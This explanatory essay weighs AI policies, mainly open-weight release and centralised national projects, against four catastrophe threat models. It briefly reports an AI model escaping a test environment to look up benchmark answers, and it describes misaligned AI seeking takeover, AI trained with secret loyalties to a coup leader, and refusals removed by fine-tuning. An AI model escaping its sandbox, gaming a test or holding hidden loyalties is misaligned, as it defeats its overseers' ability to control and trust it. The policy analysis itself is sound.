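# AI policies whose value reverses between threat models

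## What does it mean for an AI policy to flip sign?

Some policies for governing AI reduce one danger and increase another. The plainest case is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that its training produces, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its full weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the weights, a small country or a start-up with enough hardware can run a model not far behind the best in the world without depending on a few American firms, but so can a criminal gang. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the previous version, Kimi K3, performed when British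 and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, though the network had no active defenders.

Nobody can recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so the decision whether to publish has to be made before the evidence is available. People who mainly fear attackers will want to prevent publication, while those who mainly fear that a few executives or officials will have the best AI to themselves will want to encourage it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the public debate in these terms, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds the same split in the research literature, where AI safety researchers worry about misuse and AI ethics researchers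 about power and access.

The two camps hold different threat models. A threat model is an account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, including who or what does the harm, by what steps and how fast. A policy flips sign when its expected effect is good under one threat model and bad under another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related idea in a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He defines a "crucial consideration" as an argument that would overturn one's earlier conclusions about where to direct one's efforts. A crucial consideration changes those conclusions once somebody notices it, but people can know about a sign flip for years and still be unable to decide whether the policy is good, because they cannot find out which threat model is right.

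### Four threat models

Misuse is the simplest of the four. The harm comes from people who intend it, such as a terrorist group or a hostile state. They download a capable model, steal one or use an ordinary account, and they strip or evade its safeguards. The model then gives them expertise they lack, for instance in making a pathogen or finding software vulnerabilities, and they attack before anyone has a defence ready. An attack could take days, and needs no further progress in AI once the attackers can get access to a capable enough model.

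Keeping the model away from attackers breaks this chain early, while getting the defence out first breaks it late. How well the second approach works depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability available to everyone helps attackers or defenders more. The balance differs between fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. In software, defences can move at the speed of AI too, and defenders get some warning because the strongest hacking abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lead over open-weight models at 4 to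 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Power concentration also involves people with bad intentions, but these people already hold power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them and collect taxes, and those people could refuse. The threat begins when AI can do this work instead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt a coup, and describes three ways they could do it.

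On one route, AI systems are openly loyal to a leader. For example, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not which to put first, so some of them will carry out an illegal order.

Another route is secret loyalties. In this scenario, the chief executive of an AI company has already replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI. He orders it to make the next generation loyal to him while appearing to serve everybody. Each generation builds the next the same way, until an army buys its control systems from the company.

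In the remaining route, exclusive access, a small group has far better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and uses it to build or seize the force it needs. This route does not require anyone to put AI into the army. Exclusive access also helps with the other two routes, since outside auditors with weaker AI would struggle to find a loyalty that stronger AI had hidden.

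The seizure might take days after a long preparation, or it could be slow. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson includes the case of an elected leader who removes the checks on his own power over a decade or two, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. Forethought's remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. The report also recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no group can out-plan everyone else. This last recommendation conflicts with the usual protection against misuse, which is to let fewer people have the capability.

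Fast takeoff is a claim about the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems could take over AI research and compress years of advances into months or less. A leading company that employs thousands of researchers could then run AI systems equivalent to millions of them, and these would produce better AI systems, which would do the research better still. This acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and is not in itself a catastrophe.

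It becomes a threat when the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the usual argument. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and so is preventing others from changing that goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to take control. If such systems improved slowly, people could learn from several generations of weaker ones, but if they go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, the first serious warning may come too late to act on. The result is an AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves hold power.

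Several steps in this chain could fail. Progress may not speed up so much, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, because experiments need computing power, or because some tasks are hard to automate. Reliable alignment would remove the motive. If neither of these breaks the chain, people would have to slow progress themselves. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare the means in advance, such as an option to pause particular research workloads in data centres, because ordinary policymaking could not keep up once the acceleration had begun.

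Speed also makes power concentration worse, even if alignment succeeds. At today's pace, a lead of a few months over a rival matters little, but if the leader automates its research first, the same lead could become an enormous gap in ability. Davidson counts the speed of takeoff among the main risk factors for a human power grab. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think the others. So a fast takeoff with perfectly aligned AI would be the good outcome for anyone worried about AI takeover, but could be close to the worst for anyone worried about coups. Forethought notes that both dangers could also occur in turn, if a leader staged a successful coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal and then lost power to them.

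Gradual disempowerment can happen without a plotter or a jump in capability. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems have needed people in order to function. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages, and firms therefore make what workers want. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals around 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have extended schooling and political rights partly to get them. Cultures have also depended on people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

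AI could remove firms' and states' need for people. A firm replaces staff because its competitors have done so. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the state comes to live on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. Automated police do not refuse orders, and AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Attempts to fix the problem can move it elsewhere. If the state supports everyone the market no longer employs, it gains a hold over its citizens just when it needs them least. Every step may look like ordinary progress, with GDP growing throughout, until people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them.

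It is much less clear how to prevent this than how to prevent the other threats. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting the influence of AI systems, strengthening human control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough, because every system in this scenario may be doing exactly what somebody asked.

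Power concentration and gradual disempowerment can call for opposite responses, even though both arise when human cooperation is no longer needed. For example, a strong state that redistributes the profits of AI protects people from poverty under gradual disempowerment, but it is also what someone planning a coup would want to seize.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

To compare policies across threat models one needs some way of adding up. A person's credence in a threat model is the probability that he or she assigns to its being right. The expected value of a policy is its average effect, with each effect weighted by the credence in the threat model where it occurs:

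Expected value = sum over threat models of (credence in the threat model × effect of the policy if that threat model is right)

A policy's effect is how much better or worse things go with it than without it. The effect combines the change in the chance of a catastrophe with a severity weight, which expresses how bad that catastrophe is relative to others. If a policy cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe by four percentage points, and each point counts as one unit, its effect under misuse is +4. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be twice as bad would count each percentage point of dictatorship risk as two units.

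Now take a policy that gains 4 units if misuse is the right threat model and loses 6 if power concentration is right. Strict limits on who may use frontier models, the most capable of their time, might look like this. Write *p* for the credence in misuse, and assume for the moment that exactly one of the two threat models is right. The expected value is

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.6. That figure is the break-even probability. In general it equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

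The policy is worth +1 at a credence of 0.7 in misuse and −1 at a credence of 0.5, so two people can agree on everything the policy would do and still vote on opposite sides. They can also split if they agree on the credence but differ over severity. If one of them doubles the weight on power concentration, the loss becomes 12 and the break-even probability rises to 12/16, or 0.75, so a credence of 0.7 no longer justifies the policy for that person.

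With four threat models, 0.6 is no longer a fixed threshold. Suppose half of one's credence goes to fast takeoff and gradual disempowerment, and the policy makes no difference under either. For the policy to have positive expected value, credence in misuse must then be more than 1.5 times credence in power concentration. Credences of 0.3 and 0.2 break even, since 0.3 × 4 and 0.2 × 6 are both 1.2.

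More than one threat model may be right at once. The sum is still correct if the policy's effects under each model simply add together, but not if the dangers interact. For example, fast takeoff aggravates power concentration, so a policy's effect in a world with both may differ from the total of its two separate effects. A correct sum would therefore include a separate entry for that combination.

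All of these numbers are invented. Real ones would rest heavily on judgement, because the evidence for the threat models is uneven and people who have read the same evidence disagree about the probabilities. The arithmetic still helps show which disagreements matter. If a policy's effect is positive under every threat model, its expected value is positive whatever the credences. If the effect is positive under one threat model and negative under another, the expected value can be positive or negative depending on the credences, so the choice of threat model can determine whether the policy should be adopted at all.

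Even under a single threat model, the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models open-weight release mathematically, with attackers as the only source of danger. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a substitute elsewhere. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries find one after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so restriction delays defenders longer. In the simplest version of the model, there can be a threshold above which adversaries find substitutes so quickly that open release does better than controlled access. But faster adversaries alone don't settle which policy is better, because open release also gives the model to casual attackers who would never have found a substitute, and it cannot be reversed. A fuller version compares four policies, from controlled access to almost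 unrestricted release, and each is best under some of the assumptions considered. The "+4 under misuse" in the worked example is therefore itself an estimate, and for some policies even the plus sign is open to dispute.

### Cases that resemble a sign flip

Better medical countermeasures against engineered pathogens would be very valuable if misuse is the main danger, but of little value if gradual disempowerment is. Someone who moves from the first view to the second should want to spend less on them but has no reason to oppose them, because their value is smaller but still positive. The sign can flip when countermeasures are compared with another use of the same money. If the money would otherwise have gone into protecting people's economic and political influence, choosing countermeasures instead is a gain under misuse and a loss under gradual disempowerment. Anyone who claims that a policy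 flips sign should therefore say what the policy would replace.

A trade-off between dangers that are all real at once is harder to tell apart from a sign flip. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, an AI system that reliably does what its users want will not seize power for itself, but it will help a user who wants to seize power. Successful alignment therefore lowers the risk of AI takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, in which they include human power grabs. They regard this as a trade-off that varies with circumstances, since some approaches to alignment might reduce one risk without increasing the other. Both risks can be present in the same world, and a person who knew that both were real would still have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

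In a pure sign flip, the gain of 4 and the loss of 6 occur under different threat models, so finding out which model is right settles what to do. Research into which danger is real is then very valuable. If the gain and loss occur together, the policy is worth −2 whichever threat model is right, so that research has almost no value and effort is better spent on a technique that avoids the loss.

Real disputes often involve both trade-offs and sign flips, and their labels are not a reliable guide to which is which. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a forum post about existential risk ("x-risk"), considers a developer who mainly fears misuse by others and believes itself the most ethical of the competitors. Such a developer has reason to race ahead of the rest, which increases the risk of accidents. The title calls this a trade-off, but the argument describes a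 sign flip at least as much, because racing looks attractive only to someone who puts misuse by rivals first and looks reckless to someone who puts accidents first.

Bad design can also make a sound policy look as if it had flipped. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly drafted power to slow AI research could allow a government to slow every company except a favoured one. Such a rule would increase power concentration, but a better draft would remove the exemption. A policy counts as flipping if the harm remains even in the best version that anyone could realistically enact.

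Open weights are a useful case for this test because developers have tried to remove the harm through design. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data ahead of the planned release of the model's weights. If a developer could remove a dangerous skill completely, and nobody could train it back in, much of the misuse objection would apply only to careless releases. But much of the value of open weights comes from the freedom to modify the model. AISI points out that no provider can alter or withdraw the model that users build on, and that for the same reason the developer cannot monitor its use, ban an abuser or repair a safeguard in copies already released. The benefit and the harm come from the same property, so careful design can reduce the conflict but probably not remove it.

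### First expectations for six policies

The table applies the four causal chains to six disputed policies. A centralised project is a single organisation, usually tied to a government, that does all frontier AI development in a country or alliance. Control of compute means allowing only a few holders to have the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Obedient AI systems follow the instructions of whoever controls them. "Better" and "worse" are relative to not having the policy. The entries are first expectations to be tested, and the reasons show where a test could overturn them.

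| Policy | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Worse: nobody can withdraw a dangerous model | Worse: attackers get the model too | Better: more people hold strong AI | Unclear: wider ownership, but faster replacement of workers |
| Centralised project | Better, if it ends racing | Better: fewer places to steal from | Worse: one organisation to capture | Unclear: could pace adoption, but the state needs citizens less |
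| Control of compute | Better: gives a means to slow down | Better: fewer can train dangerous models | Worse: the holders gain power | Unclear: depends on whom the holders answer to |
| Fast deployment | Worse: less time for testing | Unclear: arms attackers and defenders | Better: narrows the gap between insiders and the public | Worse: speeds up replacement of people |
| Slowing development | Better: more time to correct mistakes | Better: more time to build defences | Unclear: depends on who is exempt | Better: more time for institutions to adapt |
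| Obedient AI systems | Better: people can correct or stop them | Worse: they obey attackers too | Worse: they obey a coup leader too | Unclear: obedience does not keep people necessary |

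## Should the weights of the most capable models be released?

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it, because each downloaded copy runs on its user's machines, without the filters, logs and bans that protect a closed model. The copy does keep one safeguard, since the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which developers train into models, is part of the weights. But users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and examples in which it complies will remove the refusals at little cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, with no sign of it in the standard tests. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

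Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive fine-tuning, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge or resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but early. Open models are further behind on safety than on ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that came within a few months of the best American models in ability. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that someone will soon run the model without safeguards.

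Published weights can't be recalled, so even a short delay has some value. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai launched its next model as a paid service and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk.

### Misuse

How much harm a release does through misuse depends on what attackers could do without it. Researchers call the added harm the marginal risk. The idea became central in 2023 and 2024, after President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the arguments and found many of the effects ambiguous or hard to measure, so people tended to fall back on the issue they already cared about most. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that critics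 should have to show what a model adds to existing tools such as web search. They found the research then available too limited to establish this. The Commerce Department opposed restrictions for the time being and favoured monitoring.

A rough formula shows what the answer depends on. If nobody released the model, attackers would have to wait for an equally good one that they could use freely, and so would many defenders. So

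Net harm of release = *a* × (attackers' wait) − *d* × (defenders' wait)

where *a* is the harm attackers would do with the model in a year and *d* is the harm defenders would prevent with it. With Commey's baseline waits of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 for ordinary defenders, release reduces harm whenever *d* is more than about 0.73 times *a*, so defenders can be somewhat less effective than attackers and openness still comes out ahead. Casual attackers spoil this result, because all the harm they do counts against the release.

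Many attackers today would use an older open model if they didn't have a new one, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of what that implies. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking ability rose as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security-related material in its general data and to security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material and tasks left in solved 90.5% of the tests, and the released version solved 81%.

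The cuts doubled the failure rate but achieved little in absolute terms, since the model still solved 81% of the tasks, down from 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of them a few months earlier, so most of the new hacking ability seems to come with general programming skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matches a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks.

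The cuts look better by the standard of marginal risk, which compares a release with what attackers can already download. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The cuts took Kimi from being more useful to an attacker than V4.1-Flash to being slightly less useful. But marginal risk has a serious weakness as a rule for single releases, because DeepSeek and every later developer could truthfully claim that their next model adds little while the total risk keeps growing.

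Whether releasing the weights does net harm depends on the offence-defence balance. Software is the more hopeful field. In Nvidia's public letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), 25 companies and organisations support openness because, they argue, attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find flaws and rehearse their response. Moonshot adds the example of teams that maintain old code which rarely gets a security review.

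But defenders can find flaws faster than they can install the fixes on people's machines. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Wide access to a model like this favours organisations that can update within hours and hurts those that take months, such as a hospital with old equipment.

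The further open models trail closed ones, the more warning defenders get. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

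The warning time is longer on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, and AISI found four to seven months for hacking. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If developers tune their models to the public tests, the usual figures understate how far behind open models are.

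A three-month head start is useful for someone repairing software but would do little for someone making a vaccine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and production of Covid vaccines.

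In 2025, the evidence that models could do this was weak. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from that year, by the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that an attacker using the AI of the time would still need substantial expertise in biology, although RAND judged that language models were fast approaching expert level. Models have improved a great deal since then. It is also unclear how well physical barriers would stop an attacker. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, stresses that an attacker with a recipe still needs laboratories and suppliers, and that a company that synthesises DNA can refuse an order. Those barriers matter much less if Amodei is right that common materials are enough.

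Under the misuse threat model, releasing the weights of any model that gives real help with pathogens probably does more harm than good. For hacking, the net effect of release is uncertain and depends largely on how quickly fixes reach vulnerable machines.

### Power concentration

A business that rents a closed model depends on the owner's prices and goodwill, and has no good way to check what the owner trained the model to do. The AI Frontiers commentator calls this "digital feudalism" and fears that small firms and public agencies will automate all their work with tools rented from a handful of companies. Organisations that have the weights can inspect a model for hidden behaviour before relying on it, adapt it to their own work, and keep their data to themselves. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

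Open weights also weaken the exclusive-access route to a coup that Forethought describes. If everybody can run a model three months behind the frontier, the plotters' advantage is roughly three months plus whatever they have kept secret. Courts, journalists and rival companies would have strong AI of their own, and auditors could use open models to look for secret loyalties in other systems.

Running a model independently can take a lot of hardware, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), and Forkast reports that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of recent years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take eighteen of them. That is feasible for a university but not for a household. Most people who use the model will rent chips from a cloud company, and will depend on that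 company instead of the model's developer. They are still better off, because they can take the same weights to another cloud.

Open models also come from only a few companies. The AI Frontiers commentator concedes that if progress keeps requiring more computing power, only a few rich firms will be able to train frontier models, and those firms may stop giving them away. Meta has already suggested that it may keep its most advanced models closed. At present, the best protection against dependence on American AI companies is the willingness of Chinese companies to keep releasing open models.

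Open weights can also help a would-be dictator. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, but a general who has the weights can fine-tune the refusal away. This matters little in a large state that could order a compliant model from its own suppliers, but more in a small state whose ruler could not have built one. On balance, releasing the weights still reduces the risk of power concentration. The case for release is strongest against a coup by the leaders of an AI company, because their main advantage is exclusive access to the models.

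### Fast takeoff

Nick Bostrom set out the main worry in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. But he argued that as advanced AI came close, openness about source code and science could tighten the race until no developer could win it while using a safety method that slowed its work. A company that spent six months checking its system for hidden goals would keep a two-year lead but lose a three-month one.

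He wrote before large language models, and his argument only partly applies to open weights. Published weights give rivals a strong base to build on and let more groups use AI to do AI research. But training the next frontier model still takes a great many chips, which published weights don't provide. Open models may even slow the leaders down. CSET raises the possibility that customers will switch to free models, which would leave closed developers with less revenue to invest in expensive research. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger.

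The main benefit of releasing the weights here is outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings and look for signs of deception, which they cannot do through a chat window. The signatories of the July letter argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They are surely right, but finding a flaw in a released model does not fix the copies people already have. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a closed model did this, its developer could correct the fault for every user at once, but old copies of an open model keep the fault for as long as anyone runs them.

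Open models' lag behind the frontier reduces both the harm and the benefit of releasing them. During a takeoff lasting a few months, the dangerous system would probably be inside a leading company, and a model three months behind it would be far weaker. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached today's open-model scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer than 93 days. Releasing models that are clearly behind the frontier therefore seems to have a small effect under this threat model, and it is unclear whether that effect is good or bad. Releasing a model that can itself do most of the work of AI research would be much worse. Governments could no longer pause that research by dealing with a few companies, and nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be misaligned.

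### Gradual disempowerment

Supporters of open weights often talk about ownership. The signatories of the July letter want organisations to own the value they create with AI, including their improved models and accumulated knowledge, instead of leaving it with a supplier. They also want AI to spread cheaply into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. But cheap and rapid spread also hastens the replacement of workers, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. A free model makes it cheaper for one firm to start replacing its workers and harder for its competitors to avoid doing the same.

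Owning a copy of a model does not replace a wage. Anyone can have the same weights, so a copy is not scarce and cannot earn its owner much. An accountant who loses her job to an open model can download it, but so can her former clients. The income goes to the owners of things that remain scarce, such as chips, electricity, land and private data. To keep their economic influence through ownership, people will need a share of those.

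The case for openness is stronger on cultural grounds. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whom CSET quotes, argued that proprietary systems would soon mediate everyone's "digital diet", and that open ones would protect cultural diversity. A school system or a small language community can adapt an open model to its own purposes, which gives people some say over what AI systems write and teach. That is valuable even if it doesn't help wages. Whether release is better overall depends on how much good institutions would do with a slower transition. If they would use the time to prepare, faster replacement does a lot of harm. If they would do little with it, faster replacement does little harm, and wide control of the technology is the better goal.

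### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 started a public dispute over these arguments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model, launched on 16 July, shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The industry letter was published on 24 July, and its first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, to which Amodei responded on 27 July.

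The two sides agree on several points. Both oppose a ban, Amodei partly because the people he worries about are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Both sides want targeted legal measures against the illicit copying of closed models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

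The signatories and Amodei disagree on an empirical question, whether broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers and makes safeguards easier to develop. The signatories believe it does, although they write only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. They are partly discussing different fields, and each side could be right about its own. The signatories' example is cybersecurity, and they never mention biology, while Amodei's main example is a virus.

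The signatories and Amodei also fear different concentrations of power. The signatories worry about a few closed companies, while Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. He considers open weights irrelevant to that threat, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. He would instead keep advanced chips from such governments. He says little about the risk that a company like his own could hold too much power, which is the case where open weights help most. Commercial interest doesn't show who is right, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

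The policies that the signatories and Amodei support differ mainly in when someone has to produce evidence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Since nobody can undo a release, waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable only if the first harm is likely to be small, which is plausible for most hacking but not a safe assumption for a pandemic.

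### Releasing weights only after testing

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on risk. Public institutes such as the UK's AISI would work with specialists in each field to set risk thresholds and test models against them. Developers could publish the weights of any model that stays below the thresholds, which Özcan and colleagues expect most models to do. If a model exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, vetted researchers could receive it under security rules, much as they receive medical data from UK Biobank. Other users could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without holding its weights.

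This concedes to advocates of openness that publication is the norm and that "open" is not in itself a risk category. Amodei's version would also exempt the less capable models of start-ups and universities. It concedes more to the other side, because nobody could publish a highly capable model before its test results were in. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without them. Even the AI Frontiers commentator would accept compulsory outside evaluation and a documented decision before release, but would restrict a model only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. The commentator would therefore allow publication when the tests are inconclusive, while Özcan and colleagues would not.

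Tests before release may often be inconclusive. A test can show that a model writes working exploits, but the offence-defence balance also depends on how fast hospitals install updates and how fast factories make vaccines, which no test of a model measures. Amodei's hope that testing before release will settle the question is therefore too optimistic. Testers also have to try the model after hostile fine-tuning, since attackers will use that version. Vetted downloads need tight security, because one leaked copy has the same effect as publishing the weights. The scheme also fails if one capable developer stays outside it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a high risk that its closed model Opus 4 would help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that did better on general tests. Amodei accepts that testing would have to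 include China, and thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too.

Tiered access works less well when the threat is concentration of power. It withholds the strongest models, where exclusive access matters most, and whoever does the vetting decides which outsiders get them. Spreading that decision over several institutes in different countries would help.

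Much depends on whether the threshold for release is relative or absolute. Moonshot uses a relative one. It does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a sensible rule for software as far as it goes, because defenders have had some time to use stronger tools. But it sets no ceiling, so the models attackers can download may become more capable as closed models do. The closed models in the comparison also run behind filters and monitoring that the open one lacks. In biology, defence takes years and a three-month delay helps defenders very little, so the threshold has to be absolute and stay fixed however capable closed models become.

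An absolute limit on biological capabilities would barely affect ordinary users if developers could remove the dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. Moonshot's experience with hacking is discouraging, but hacking grows out of general programming skill and may be harder to separate than specialised knowledge of pathogens. Amodei cites work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open weights safer. If such methods work, most of the conflict between preventing biological misuse and distributing power widely goes away. Otherwise the threshold will eventually rule out every frontier model, and the decision to release weights will again depend on which threat model one believes.

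## Should frontier AI be built in one national project?

If developers keep the weights of the strongest models secret, somebody has to decide who holds them. In the United States, several competing companies hold them today. A centralised project would give them to a single organisation instead, but people who call for public control of AI differ widely on what kind of organisation that should be.

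### Forms of public control

One form of national project is a state laboratory. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research would continue under congressional oversight in something like the existing national laboratories, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities.

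A government can also nationalise companies and leave them running separately. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Schneier (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that the government would gain voting shares and equal representation on each board, and could block harmful decisions. The companies could still race each other, though, so public ownership doesn't by itself centralise AI development.

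In a public-private consortium, companies would keep their owners but pool their chips and researchers under a government contract. A multinational body would divide control among several governments so no single leader could direct it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a looser coalition whose members train their own models at the same time on their own chips. This would keep several independent projects, but the United States has little reason to treat its allies as equal partners while it is so far ahead of them.

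Officials can also control private companies informally, by telling them what they may release and to whom. This requires no purchase, merger or new law, and it has developed further in practice than other forms of control.

### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, updated in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean merging the Western projects or closing all but the leading one, and "Western" to mean mostly American.

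A single project would have no domestic rival to beat, so racing between Western companies should fall. It might not fall by much, because teams inside the project could race each other, and regulation might restrain several companies almost as well as a merger would. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can recognise them.

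A national project's effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety testing. Pooling American chips should lengthen the lead, so going faster now could let the country slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might pool its own chips in response, and might do so more efficiently than the United States. A merged project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A government that had created the project to beat China would find a pause hard to defend, however long its lead.

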